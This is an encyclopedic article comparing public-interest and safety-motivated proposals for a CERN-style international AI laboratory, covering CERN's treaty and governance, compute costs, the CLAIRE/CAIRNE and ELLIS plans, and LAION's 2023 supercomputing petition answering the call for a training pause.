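# Proposals for a CERN-style public AI laboratory: public-interest and safety versions compared

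## What CERN is, and what a "CERN for AI" can mean

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed research institution for artificial intelligence (AI) that several states would fund and govern together. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have shared since 1954. Since 2017, scientists, campaigners and policy researchers have used the phrase for plans that share little beyond joint public funding. Public-interest proposals mainly seek public access, open research and independence from a few companies or foreign states. Safety-motivated proposals aim mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI by doing the critical research jointly. In some versions, that research would take place inside one closed laboratory that would replace all others.

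### The laboratory near Geneva

Twelve states approved CERN's founding treaty in 1953. The conference record on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website for laws and treaties, lists Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. Europe was losing its best physicists to the United States, and no European country could match the American or Soviet effort alone. Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), a European confederation of AI laboratories, say governments also wanted control over atomic science because they thought Europe could not otherwise be independent. They campaign for an AI counterpart, and their account of the 1950s closely resembles their account of today. But Chatham House, a London policy institute that is less enthusiastic about the idea, describes similar beginnings,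 with Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbying governments for a joint laboratory to rebuild European science.

Founding CERN took five years. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the documents that mark the stages: a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a cultural conference in Lausanne in 1949, a UNESCO resolution in 1950, a February 1952 agreement that set up a provisional council of states, and the July 1953 convention, which entered into force on 29 September 1954.

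CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to pure, fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work. Article II contains the two rules that matter most for an AI version. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or otherwise make them generally available. Both rules appear in the original text, reproduced in the British foreign ministry's treaty series (FCDO, 1960), and in the amended version of 1971. However, Article III allows a member state to withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security.

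Member states govern CERN through a Council, in which each state has up to two delegates and one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Chatham House notes that in practice one delegate represents the government and the other the country's scientists, though the convention doesn't specify this split. The Council decides ordinary questions by simple majority. Approving the budget requires two thirds of the states voting, approving a major new programme requires two thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member requires all of them to agree. A Director-General runs the laboratory, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

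Every three years, the CERN Council sets a scale of contributions based on each member state's average net national income. It can cap a large contributor's share of a programme or reduce a poorer state's contribution. A country that joins late also pays towards equipment that the others have already bought. CERN now has 25 member states and a budget of about 1.5 billion Swiss francs for 2026.

The laboratory's main job has been to provide machines that physicists could not get elsewhere. The best known is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on for about a decade before it ran. Researchers come to the shared site for varying periods and then return to their home institutions. CAIRNE lists this exchange among the six attributes behind its own proposal.

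### Models, compute and the cost of training

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules a programmer writes. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best of its time.

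Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. Engineers often count it in accelerators or GPU hours. An accelerator here is a chip specialised for AI work, unrelated to the particle accelerators at CERN. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, linked in a cluster.

A model's weights are a file that is easy to copy. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish it as open weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, nobody can take back the downloaded copies. Fully open-source AI includes the code and training data as well as the weights.

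Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can steer compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, while data, algorithms and trained models spread freely. This difference between chips and files also explains why states might share a laboratory. A developer pays the large cost of training before anyone uses the model, and that cost is the same whether one country or thirty then use it. Thirty governments could therefore split the bill and each receive a complete copy of the weights. Pooling does much less to reduce the cost of running the model, because that cost grows with use.

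Estimates of the fixed cost depend on what is counted. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of $2 billion for a single leading frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that supports a CERN for AI, estimates that a whole world-class developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme, and the yearly amount is six or seven times CERN's annual budget. The think tank adds that top AI chips cost more than any single European company or country can afford. This seems too strong for the largest countries, which could find €10 billion a year for something they considered as important as defence. The estimate is better evidence that sharing the cost would be attractive than that it is necessary.

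### How the phrase spread

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who had recently sold an AI start-up to Uber, first proposed the idea publicly at the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a Geneva centre for security policy. That July he set it out in a New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He argued that university laboratories were too small to build a machine that truly reads, because this requires advances in language processing, knowledge representation and inference, each a lifetime's work for one group. Corporate laboratories had the resources but spent them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. The largest "open" effort he cited was OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff. Marcus envied CERN's thousands of scientists and its habit of sharing results with the world. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to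 read, with the results as a public good.

Marcus's argument is now partly outdated. He saw the bottleneck as people and breadth of expertise, and hardly mentioned compute. Corporate laboratories have since built machines that read and write well, largely by scaling up the deep learning he thought insufficient. Since companies have shown that they can produce the breakthroughs, a case for a CERN for AI now has to rest on the cost of compute and on who controls the results.

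In a survey of AI initiatives in the European Union, Stix (2021) still attributes the "CERN for AI" to a single advocate, gives its status as "unclear", and lists it alongside two open letters from groups of European researchers. The idea was already moving towards European policy, since Stix describes it as a pan-European organisation, whereas Marcus had asked for an international one.

The first of those letters, ELLIS (2018), appeared in April. In it, machine learning researchers proposed an intergovernmental European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems with sites in several countries, each with around €100 million for infrastructure and a yearly budget rising to €30 million over ten years. They named the European Molecular Biology Laboratory as their model, but The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) likened the plan to CERN because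 both were meant to reverse a brain drain. The CLAIRE letter followed in June. Its signatories wanted to cover every branch of AI, and they proposed a network of laboratories with a central facility that would have no permanent scientific staff. On CLAIRE's website, Philipp Slusallek of the German research centre DFKI calls CERN "an excellent model" because many laboratories do the core research and gain by coordinating it, whereas other people associate the name with one enormous machine.

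Calls for a "CERN for AI" surged in 2023, after text and image generators had come into everyday use and alarm about them had spread to governments. Of the seven works that Sastry and colleagues cite for the phrase, three date from 2023, three from 2022 and one from 2019. The motives also widened. Neither Marcus's article nor the original ELLIS proposal mentions severe harm from advanced AI, but by 2023 it was a central concern for advocates such as Ian Hogarth, later chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Chatham House recounts that he wanted safer research in a controlled, centralised setting free of the profit motive. Politicians have since adopted the phrase, and Hoos and Irgens complain that the European Commission is diluting it.

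### Four purposes under one name

Sastry and colleagues separate four technical objectives that a CERN for AI could have:

- It could provide computing resources for any large AI research project.
- A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models, with the aim of doing so safely and sharing the benefits broadly.
- A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy or medical research.
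- A "CERN for AI Safety" would work on understanding and controlling how AI systems behave.

The applied programme could run inside any of the other three, so most of the debate is about shared compute, a joint builder of frontier models, and a joint safety laboratory. These need different things. A computing centre serves many users and may never train a model of its own. A frontier builder would commit most of its chips to a few very large training runs, so outside researchers would have to wait or go elsewhere. A safety laboratory needs some compute, but above all it needs access to the most capable models, whoever built them.

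*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" focused only on safety and modelled on CERN and the fusion reactor ITER. The project would bring together leading experts and give them significant compute and engineering capacity. It would get access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. A separate institution in the paper, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", would pursue powerful AI jointly and spread its benefits. The Safety Project need not be intergovernmental, so it is a borderline case of a "CERN for AI".

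Advocates who agree on the purpose of a CERN for AI still disagree about its physical form. GCSP asks whether it should be a centralised facility, a distributed network or a cooperative funding mechanism.

### Where the analogy holds

CERN's rules suit particle physics, which has no product to sell and little military use. Its main instrument, the accelerator, works only when complete, and no company owned a better one when CERN began. AI differs in each of these respects, though the differences weaken some versions of a "CERN for AI" much more than others.

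CERN and a frontier AI laboratory differ first in what they produce. CERN's discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, earn no licence fees, so its members lose little by publishing them, whereas companies sell frontier models. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) starts from this difference. It argues that a scientific laboratory is an odd template for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), because AGI would serve mainly commercial purposes. The paper defines AGI as AI that can match the most capable people at practically any economically valuable mental work. Tan and colleagues make a similar complaint about present models. They class CERN-for-AI proposals with research consortia that have the wrong incentives for making products and little access to capital, and they point to a run of publicly funded models that hardly anyone uses. This is a serious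 problem for a joint frontier builder that hopes to replace commercial suppliers, but it barely affects a safety laboratory, which would produce benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding bias. Chatham House reports the argument that profit-driven companies undersupply these.

The ban on military work barely restricts CERN because high-energy particles have few military uses, whereas AI has many. A joint AI laboratory could still forbid its own staff to work for armed forces. But if it also adopted CERN's duty to publish, the ban would not keep its work out of military use, because an army could download and use a published model like anyone else. If Hoos and Irgens are right about the founders' motives, CERN's members had strategic aims but still chose openness, and they benefited at home from the scientists CERN trained. That bargain looks most plausible for an AI laboratory doing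 basic research and is much harder to defend for one that builds frontier models.

An AI computing facility can be built and used in stages, unlike a collider, which produces no physics until it is complete. Chatham House considers this an advantage because a modular facility could grow much faster than earlier science megaprojects. States could also increase their investment in steps. Sastry and colleagues imagine rival states reciprocating each other's increases, with each round building trust because a country that invests heavily in the shared project is less likely to be hiding another of the same size. This reasoning works better if states, rather than companies, own the large computing clusters.

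The case for a single site is weaker when the computing can be split across several. A hundred university projects can run on ten national machines about as well as on one giant one. The chips in a frontier training run, however, exchange data constantly, so operators usually pack them into one large data centre. The comparison with a collider therefore works fairly well for a joint laboratory that trains frontier models, but poorly for general research computing. A collider can also serve for decades, whereas chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the partners in an AI laboratory would have to pay much of the capital cost again every few years.

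The last and perhaps most awkward difference is that CERN competed with other publicly funded physics, whereas the leaders in AI are companies, most of them American or Chinese. According to Tan and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the global consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the market in France. The ELLIS letter observed in 2018 that industry was already doing a significant part of basic research, and paying better.

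According to Chatham House, a safety laboratory that does not build the most capable systems would depend on companies for information about their models and would learn of problems late. Chatham House adds that good researchers might not want to work behind the frontier, and that the laboratory could even make matters worse if safety researchers left companies where they can watch new systems being developed. A laboratory that trained its own frontier models would avoid this dependence, but it would have to catch up with the companies first.

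Two further doubts have no counterpart in physics. The first is that some risks of AI appear only when people use a system, and judging them involves values as well as measurements, so a technical laboratory would address only part of the problem. The second is that the leading developers are in two rival countries. CERN has some experience with rivals. It had cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967, and Russia held observer status from 1991 until the Council suspended it in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

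CERN's legal structure is the part of the model that transfers best. In Chatham House's view, treaty status and direct contributions from governments give CERN more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have. The Centre for Future Generations supports a CERN for AI but holds that its research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" of CERN's. It looks instead to agencies modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives programme managers money and wide discretion for a limited time.

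### ITER, Airbus and Intelsat

Other joint projects answer some of these difficulties better than CERN does, each at a cost.

Like CERN, the experimental fusion reactor ITER is an expensive shared machine for science. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea all pay for it, which shows that a joint laboratory can include states that distrust one another. It is weaker evidence that an AI laboratory could do the same, because no partner had a working fusion industry to protect when it joined.

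The Airbus model addresses the CERN model's two biggest difficulties, products and private competitors. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, formed the consortium because their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing. Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* stresses that the company aimed at commercial viability from the outset, supported by public finance and advance purchase commitments. Tan and colleagues want middle-sized powers to merge their existing AI efforts into a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus. Members would share model-building, compute and one product strategy, while a national entity in each country would adapt and run the models locally. They advise starting with four laboratories instead of twenty, and with existing open models instead of an immediate multibillion-dollar training run. Such a company would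 have a different purpose from a CERN. Because it depends on sales, it has a reason to withhold what a CERN would publish. The proposal also offers little to someone whose main worry is that frontier AI is advancing too fast.

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, is an example of how votes can be divided when a technology is valuable and one country leads. Under the interim agreements of 1964, members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to inventions and technical data. Votes were allocated by expected use of the system rather than one per state. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5, but the most important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members, which meant at least some European support. Intelsat moved quickly,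 launching its first satellite in 1965 and reaching global coverage by 1969. The allies accepted American dominance partly because the agreements obliged everyone to renegotiate, and from 1973 new terms capped the American share at 40 per cent.

Forethought concedes that the parallel is loose. Governments were more involved in satellites than they have been in AI, AGI would have more important military applications, and the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did in space. The 2025 paper does not recommend a joint AGI project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and takes Intelsat as the preferred model for a project with a legal or de facto monopoly on AGI and safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. Intelsat's own near-monopoly on international satellite communications lasted a little over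 a decade. Domestic and regional satellites eroded it first, and fibre-optic cables later did the same. Intelsat was privatised in 2001.

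## A treaty-based European research centre: the CLAIRE and CAIRNE proposal

The organisation now called CAIRNE has campaigned for a CERN for AI since 2018. It was founded by the computer scientists Holger Hoos (then at Leiden University), Morten Irgens (Oslo Metropolitan University) and Philipp Slusallek (DFKI). They called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, or CLAIRE, and used the name for both their association and the institution they wanted governments to fund. Six hundred researchers launched the call in June 2018. More than 2,100 AI experts had joined them within ninety days, according to CLAIRE's 2023 statement *AI made in Europe*, and nine EU governments have expressed support. The association has grown to several hundred member organisations, but the institution does not exist.

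### A hub without permanent scientists

Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek set out the design in *A European Vision for AI* in 2018. Research laboratories across Europe would form a network and decide together which questions matter most. Some laboratories would be designated centres of excellence and act as regional hubs. A new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub, would own the equipment that no single laboratory could afford.

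The hub would have a data and computing centre that CLAIRE describes as "Google-scale", robotics laboratories, and test facilities for self-driving transport, farming and automated experiments. It would also keep a collection of datasets open to researchers across Europe. Programmers and technicians would work there permanently, while scientists would come from the network for limited periods, including sabbaticals, and then take what they had learned back to their own laboratories. The founders compared this to an extended version of Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for short stays.

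For a large project, the network's laboratories would do most of the research, and the hub would coordinate it, combine the results and scale them up. Individual researchers would keep their academic freedom. Much of the funding would depend on a scientist's track record instead of a long application, as in a German scheme that awards up to €1.25 million based on a five-page proposal.

This arrangement suits research that many groups can divide among themselves better than it suits training a frontier model, which takes a team that stays together and knows its own software and data. *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by CLAIRE and the European robotics association euRobotics, partly addresses this problem. It keeps the fixed-term visits but adds enough on-site expertise to maintain, expand and use the facilities. A hub that built models would probably need a large permanent engineering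 staff.

### From ten billion euros to a hundred

*CLAIRE in a Nutshell*, an early summary, asked for about ten times the funding of a FET Flagship for at least ten years. FET Flagships were the EU's largest research projects. The first two, on graphene and the human brain, each had a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, so CLAIRE's request comes to about €10 billion over a decade, or €1 billion a year. The summary also places the sum "in the same ballpark as CERN", whose budget CLAIRE and euRobotics later put at the equivalent of €1.4 billion a year. The EU, national governments and industry would all have contributed.

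By November 2023, the proposed budget had risen to roughly €100 billion of public money over six years, or about €16.7 billion a year, 12 to 17 times the earlier annual rate. CLAIRE and euRobotics now aimed to give Europe trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade, with a CERN for AI at the centre of the effort. They did not break down the sum, so the cost of the hub itself is unknown.

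The larger figure is at least in the right range for a frontier developer, which the Centre for Future Generations later estimated would cost €10 billion to €12 billion a year. The 2018 request for €1 billion a year is below that range. If a single leading model costs $2 billion, that budget would pay for roughly one every two years and leave nothing for other research.

In *Why an artificial intelligence moonshot for Europe is a bad idea*, the economist Wim Naudé objects that €100 billion is about 10 per cent of the EU budget, more than double the share of American federal spending that went to the Apollo programme. The comparison is misleading because the EU budget is only about 1 per cent of the EU's economic output, while the American federal budget is a far larger share of America's. Much of the moonshot money would also come from national treasuries, and €16.7 billion a year is about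 0.1 per cent of the EU's economy. The proposal is three pages long, one of which describes the two associations, and Naudé has a stronger case when he complains that it contains no cost-benefit analysis.

### Dependence, lost talent and scattered money

CLAIRE's case starts from Europe's dependence on a few companies outside Europe, which develop the AI that European firms and public services increasingly use. In its 2023 statement, CLAIRE argues that technological dependence leads to economic and geopolitical dependence, and that AI systems carry the values of the people who build them. The evidence of dependence is strong for computing power. Times Higher Education reported that the European Commission's scientific advisers noted in 2024 that even public research laboratories rely on a small number of mostly American and Chinese companies for computing power. In lecture slides, Ferrari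 (2026) put the EU's 15 "AI factories", its public computing centres for AI, at about 25,000 GPUs, compared with more than a million each for Meta and OpenAI.

Naudé accepts that Europe is behind but denies that this matters. He argues that Europeans drink excellent coffee without growing any, and could likewise import AI, regulate it as strictly as food and medicines, and specialise in what they do well. He also claims that generative AI has few valuable uses, which later progress has made outdated. The trade argument still holds, but coffee is a poor comparison because importers can buy beans from dozens of countries, while only a handful of companies in two countries sell frontier AI. Rules on imports also work only as long as the seller wants access to the market.

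A more awkward problem for CLAIRE is that a research centre would remove only part of the dependence. The hub would have to buy its accelerators from abroad, and Ferrari points out that the industry's standard software for programming them, Nvidia's CUDA, ties users to one American supplier. Good research also does not automatically become a European product. CLAIRE draws an analogy with the human genome, which the company Celera set out to sequence for profit in the 1990s while governments paid for a parallel public effort so that everyone could use the results. The public project could finish because the genome was a fixed target, but a public AI laboratory would have to keep spending to stay level with the companies.

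Almost everyone in this debate agrees that Europe is losing talent, but they offer mostly testimony as evidence. The ELLIS letter of 2018 reported that American companies were continuously trying to hire nearly all the leading people in Europe's best machine learning groups. That December, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan told Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that if the trend continued, nobody would be left in universities to teach AI.

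CLAIRE's proposed solution is less convincing than its account of the problem. The ELLIS signatories thought that AI research had plenty of money but too few posts attractive enough for outstanding people, so they proposed permanent jobs with a career path from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor. The CLAIRE Hub would offer scientists no permanent jobs. CLAIRE has a good reason for this, since a hub with its own professors would take them from the laboratories it was meant to help. But a researcher with an offer from California would get visits, better computers and perhaps a fellowship, and would still need a university to match that offer. This might keep people who would otherwise leave for lack of compute, but it would do little to keep those who leave for the salary.

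CLAIRE also blames the way Europe spends its money. In a 2023 article, Hoos and Irgens argued that the Commission in effect returns its AI funds to the member states through many modest investments, without coordinating them with national programmes. They contrasted this with American companies, which put large teams, computers and datasets behind a few clear objectives. The contrast is fair, but it compares public research grants with corporate investment. According to Commission figures reported by Science|Business, investment in European AI was €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in 2016, against €18 billion in the United States. Most of that difference was private money, so better coordination of public grants could not have closed it.

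When the Commission published its AI plans in 2020, CLAIRE itself welcomed them, and DFKI's *CLAIRE welcomes new EU plan* announced that they adopted all key parts of the CLAIRE vision. Three years later, CLAIRE wrote that Europe's investment in AI had mostly failed. Hoos and Irgens think the Commission adopted CLAIRE's language but went on spreading the money as before, and they may be right. But the 2018 vision was also vague enough for the Commission to adopt on paper without building a hub.

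### One site or a network

The remaining premise is that Europe needs a critical mass of people and machines in one place. Hoos and Irgens infer this from the American companies, whose breakthroughs they attribute to sheer scale. This is good evidence for putting a large effort under one management, but weaker evidence for housing it at a single site.

The ELLIS researchers drew the opposite conclusion from the start, taking as their model the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which operates across six sites. Each participating country would pay for its own ELLIS laboratory, but a committee of researchers from other countries would choose its fellows, so that no government could fill the posts with favourites. ELLIS also wanted to concentrate on machine learning, which its signatories considered the best route to human-level general intelligence, whereas CLAIRE wanted to fund all of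 AI, including automated reasoning and planning. Most progress since then has come from machine learning, so ELLIS made the better choice.

Officially, each group endorses the other's proposal, but Rüland found less agreement in her interviews for *How to lobby for large international science projects*. People involved told her that EU money for AI was limited and that ELLIS had no interest in supporting a very expensive rival. Critics, including ELLIS members, also told her that the CERN label made no sense because AI research does not need its computing power in one place. She notes the irony that promoters of the molecular biology laboratory had once sold it as a CERN for biology.

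In *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a network, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which it also called a distributed "CERN for AI in research". EDIRAS would give publicly employed researchers in every discipline computing power, cloud services, curated datasets, training and access to specialists. A separate council would fund research that uses AI. The advisers explicitly rejected a single flagship objective. They wanted to support scientists in any field, especially fields that rarely use AI.

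According to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024), Hoos was "thrilled" that the idea had gained ground but thought the plan too narrow, because it neglected engineering, manufacturing and public administration. He wanted a new central facility with supercomputers used only for AI, and argued that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". He also feared that the Commission could implement a distributed institute by renaming existing programmes at little cost. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, answered that EDIRAS would also involve heavy investment in new infrastructure. Her group had not named a budget, however, which made Hoos's concern hard to dispel.

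Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, gave three reasons for preferring a network:

- Researchers in every country and discipline need fair access to the new computing power.
- A prominent central institute could draw the best people away from universities and companies.
- A review of Britain's Alan Turing Institute found its centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community.

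None of these reasons is a strong argument against a central computer. They are much better arguments against a central institute with its own professors and a small board. Fair access depends on who allocates computing time, and a scientist in Tallinn can already run a job on a computer in Finland. CLAIRE's rule against permanent scientific staff is meant to prevent a drain of researchers from universities. The Turing review criticised who made the decisions, and a council with delegates from every member state would be a reasonable answer to that.

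A better argument for the network is that most of its users would need it for general research computing. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the consortium behind the Finnish-based supercomputer LUMI, told Science|Business that expanding the existing European machines would be cheaper and better than starting again. He is probably right about that kind of work, so the case for one site rests on the very large training runs that CLAIRE has wanted since 2023. In 2018 the founders wrote that CLAIRE would be "more distributed" than CERN, because AI relies less on a single experimental facility.

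A Commission source told Science|Business that member states would struggle to agree on one location for the centre, given how sensitive AI is. CERN's founders quickly settled on Geneva after considering Danish, Dutch, French and Swiss sites, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*, though only twelve states had to agree. Rüland advises scientists who lobby for such projects to combine a centre with a network, partly because more places then get a return on the money. CAIRNE's design already does this, so the disagreement is largely about how much of the money the centre would get.

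### Six attributes of CERN

CAIRNE has since become stricter about what counts as CERN-style. In early 2026 Hoos and Irgens drew on a CAIRNE report from December 2025 to list six attributes that, in CAIRNE's view, made CERN succeed. Each attribute guards against a particular way a large public laboratory can fail. Hoos and Irgens conclude that none of the Commission's AI initiatives follows the CERN model.

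An international treaty gives the laboratory political legitimacy and makes it hard for one new government, or a new Commission, to shut it down. But it takes a long time to set up, nearly five years in CERN's case. In November 2026, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* reported an EU envoy's estimate of how long Europe had left in the AI race, and no treaty organisation could be ready by then. A provisional council like CERN's would let some of the work begin sooner.

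The treaty secures long-term funding, which protects projects that outlast an election or an EU budget period. Such funding protects existing commitments better than new ones. Naudé points out that Germany has called CERN's plan for a €17 billion collider unaffordable. Governments would have this argument about an AI laboratory every few years, whenever it had to replace its chips.

Independence and purely public money are meant to stop a company, a single country or the Commission from steering the research. This is a marked change from 2018, when CLAIRE expected industry to help pay and its founders promised much closer collaboration with companies than CERN has. The new rule would exclude the joint laboratory that European governments announced in December 2026, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents as a public-private initiative. The worry about corporate influence is reasonable,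 because Amazon and Google's DeepMind were among the early backers of ELLIS while large technology companies were hiring the researchers that ELLIS wanted to keep. But without private money, the laboratory would have to persuade finance ministers to pay for everything.

Having each country send one scientific and one political delegate should keep scientists from planning work that no government will fund, and keep governments from treating the laboratory as a source of contracts for their own countries. CERN's treaty does not require this pairing, so the founders of an AI laboratory would have to add it to their own treaty.

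A single site is the proposed remedy for fragmentation, though it has the difficulties already described. Circulation of talent limits the damage a single site could do, because scientists who return home spread the benefits beyond the host country. The two attributes depend on each other. Without circulation, a poorer member state would be paying to send its best researchers abroad for good.

One successful laboratory is not enough evidence to tell which of the six features caused its success. ITER also has an international treaty, public money and one site, and it is many years late and far over its original budget. CERN may have succeeded simply because its members had a clearer goal. The list is more useful for testing whether governments are serious than for planning a successful laboratory.

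### What "trustworthy" and "human-centred" mean

The proposal has included safety from the beginning, but mainly as a quality that European AI should have and only occasionally as a reason for building the laboratory. One of CLAIRE's terms for safety is human-centred AI, which its *FAQ* defines as AI that complements human intelligence instead of replacing it, respects human values and fundamental rights, and is transparent, explainable, fair and socially compatible. In I/O Magazine (2018), Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam gave the example of software that recognises tumours. He said people fear it will make radiologists unnecessary, whereas CLAIRE wanted the two to work together.

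CLAIRE and euRobotics define "trustworthy" by the EU's seven criteria: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Naudé considers trustworthiness too vague a goal for a moonshot, since nobody could say when Europe had reached it. He has a point, because CLAIRE and euRobotics themselves describe a moonshot as something people can easily recognise as complete. Engineers can measure how often a system fails on a test, but the seven criteria set no threshold for fairness or social well-being.

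Some of the research CLAIRE proposed does relate to severe harm. The 2018 vision includes work on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. CLAIRE also argues that combining machine learning with automated reasoning would provide a basis for safe AI, because automated reasoning has already helped engineers build complex hardware and software without bugs. One of its supporters, Giuseppe De Giacomo, warned on CLAIRE's website that systems able to reprogram themselves carry significant risks, and that people must be able to understand and analyse what such systems do. Whether these methods would work on today's very large neural networks is an open question, because nobody writes down the rules such a network follows.

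The founders' strongest safety proposal was an "AI manifesto", modelled on the 1955 statement in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned about nuclear weapons. It would set limits on responsible use, consider the consequences of creating human-level AI, and define how to check whether a system stays within the limits. But the 2018 vision gives the hub no power to enforce them, and neither the vision nor the moonshot paper contains a rule for withholding a dangerous model or stopping a risky experiment. The moonshot paper describes AI as "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Many people worried about severe harm would say that such language adds to the danger. Hoos has also signed a 2025 memo for a multinational project that gives safety a larger role, but CAIRNE's six attributes do not mention safety.

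## An open supercomputing facility: the LAION petition and the public AI movement

CLAIRE's founders wanted a research centre with a large computer, but in March 2023 a much smaller group, LAION, asked governments mainly for the computer. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit association that publishes AI models, datasets and code for anyone to use. Its seven founders include Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher in Hamburg, and Jenia Jitsev, who leads a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. LAION is best known for LAION-5B, a collection of links to images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

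LAION already depended on public supercomputers. Hahn reports in *Open-source AI* that it trained openCLIP, its open version of an OpenAI model that connects images with text, on Jülich's JUWELS machine, which had about 4,000 GPUs. Jitsev thought even public machines of this size were too small for the kind of research Google and Meta were doing.

### What LAION asked for

Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, called for an international, publicly funded supercomputing facility comparable to CERN "in scale and impact". They published the petition on 29 March 2023, with these main demands:

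- The facility would have at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, about 25 times as many as JUWELS.
- Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and democratically elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.
- Its models would be open source, and would handle audio, video and program code as well as text.
- Researchers could examine the training data, which they cannot do when a company only lets them send queries to a model on its own servers.

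The facility would also contain safety laboratories with graded security levels like those used in biology labs. Small companies and public authorities could adapt the finished models to their needs while keeping full control of the weights and their data.

LAION described the machine in some detail but said almost nothing about the institution that would run it. The petition contains no budget, site, voting rule or method for dividing computing time among users. CLAIRE's proposal gave more detail about the institution than about the machine.

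LAION addressed the petition to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Several well-known researchers supported it, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, head of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, and Thomas Wolf, a founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*, the goal was 10,000 signatures. The petition had 3,627 when it closed on 28 June 2023, and nobody has built the joint facility. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the page that hosted the petition, lists the petition as failed and says the petitioner never handed it over, although its timeline also gives 1 June 2023 as a submission date.

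LAION had more success in finding allies among researchers. On 28 April 2023, it asked the European Parliament for large public supercomputers for AI research in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, an open letter about the EU's draft AI law. ELLIS supported the letter, as did Hoos and Irgens of CLAIRE, so the two rivals could at least agree on public compute. The request was more modest than the petition's. It covered only the EU, gave no number of chips, and referred to studying open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight".

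### An answer to the call for a pause

LAION wrote the petition in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted AI laboratories to pause training for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

LAION argued that a pause would make AI less safe. Some companies or states would carry on in secret, while researchers who work in the open would lose their chance to study the most advanced systems. By the end of the pause, society would know less about the dangers than if there had been no pause. LAION thought it better to let the research continue in a public laboratory where outsiders could check it. The version on openPetition warns of "obscure and potentially malicious" actors working in secret. The text on LAION's website drops those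 words and calls the pause "understandable but untenable".

The pause advocates answered most of this two days later, without naming the petition, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They wanted to stop only the largest training runs, which very few developers could afford, and to leave other research alone. They wrote that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. They also wanted oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute.

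The reply is convincing about public research. No university could train a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023, so the pause would not have held back LAION's colleagues and might have given them time to narrow the gap. The reply is less convincing about secrecy. The tracking did not yet exist and the letter had no means of enforcement, so a developer could have kept training in secret. Tracking would make this much harder, because a large cluster of chips is difficult to hide. LAION's argument therefore works best against a long pause without inspections, which the letter did not propose.

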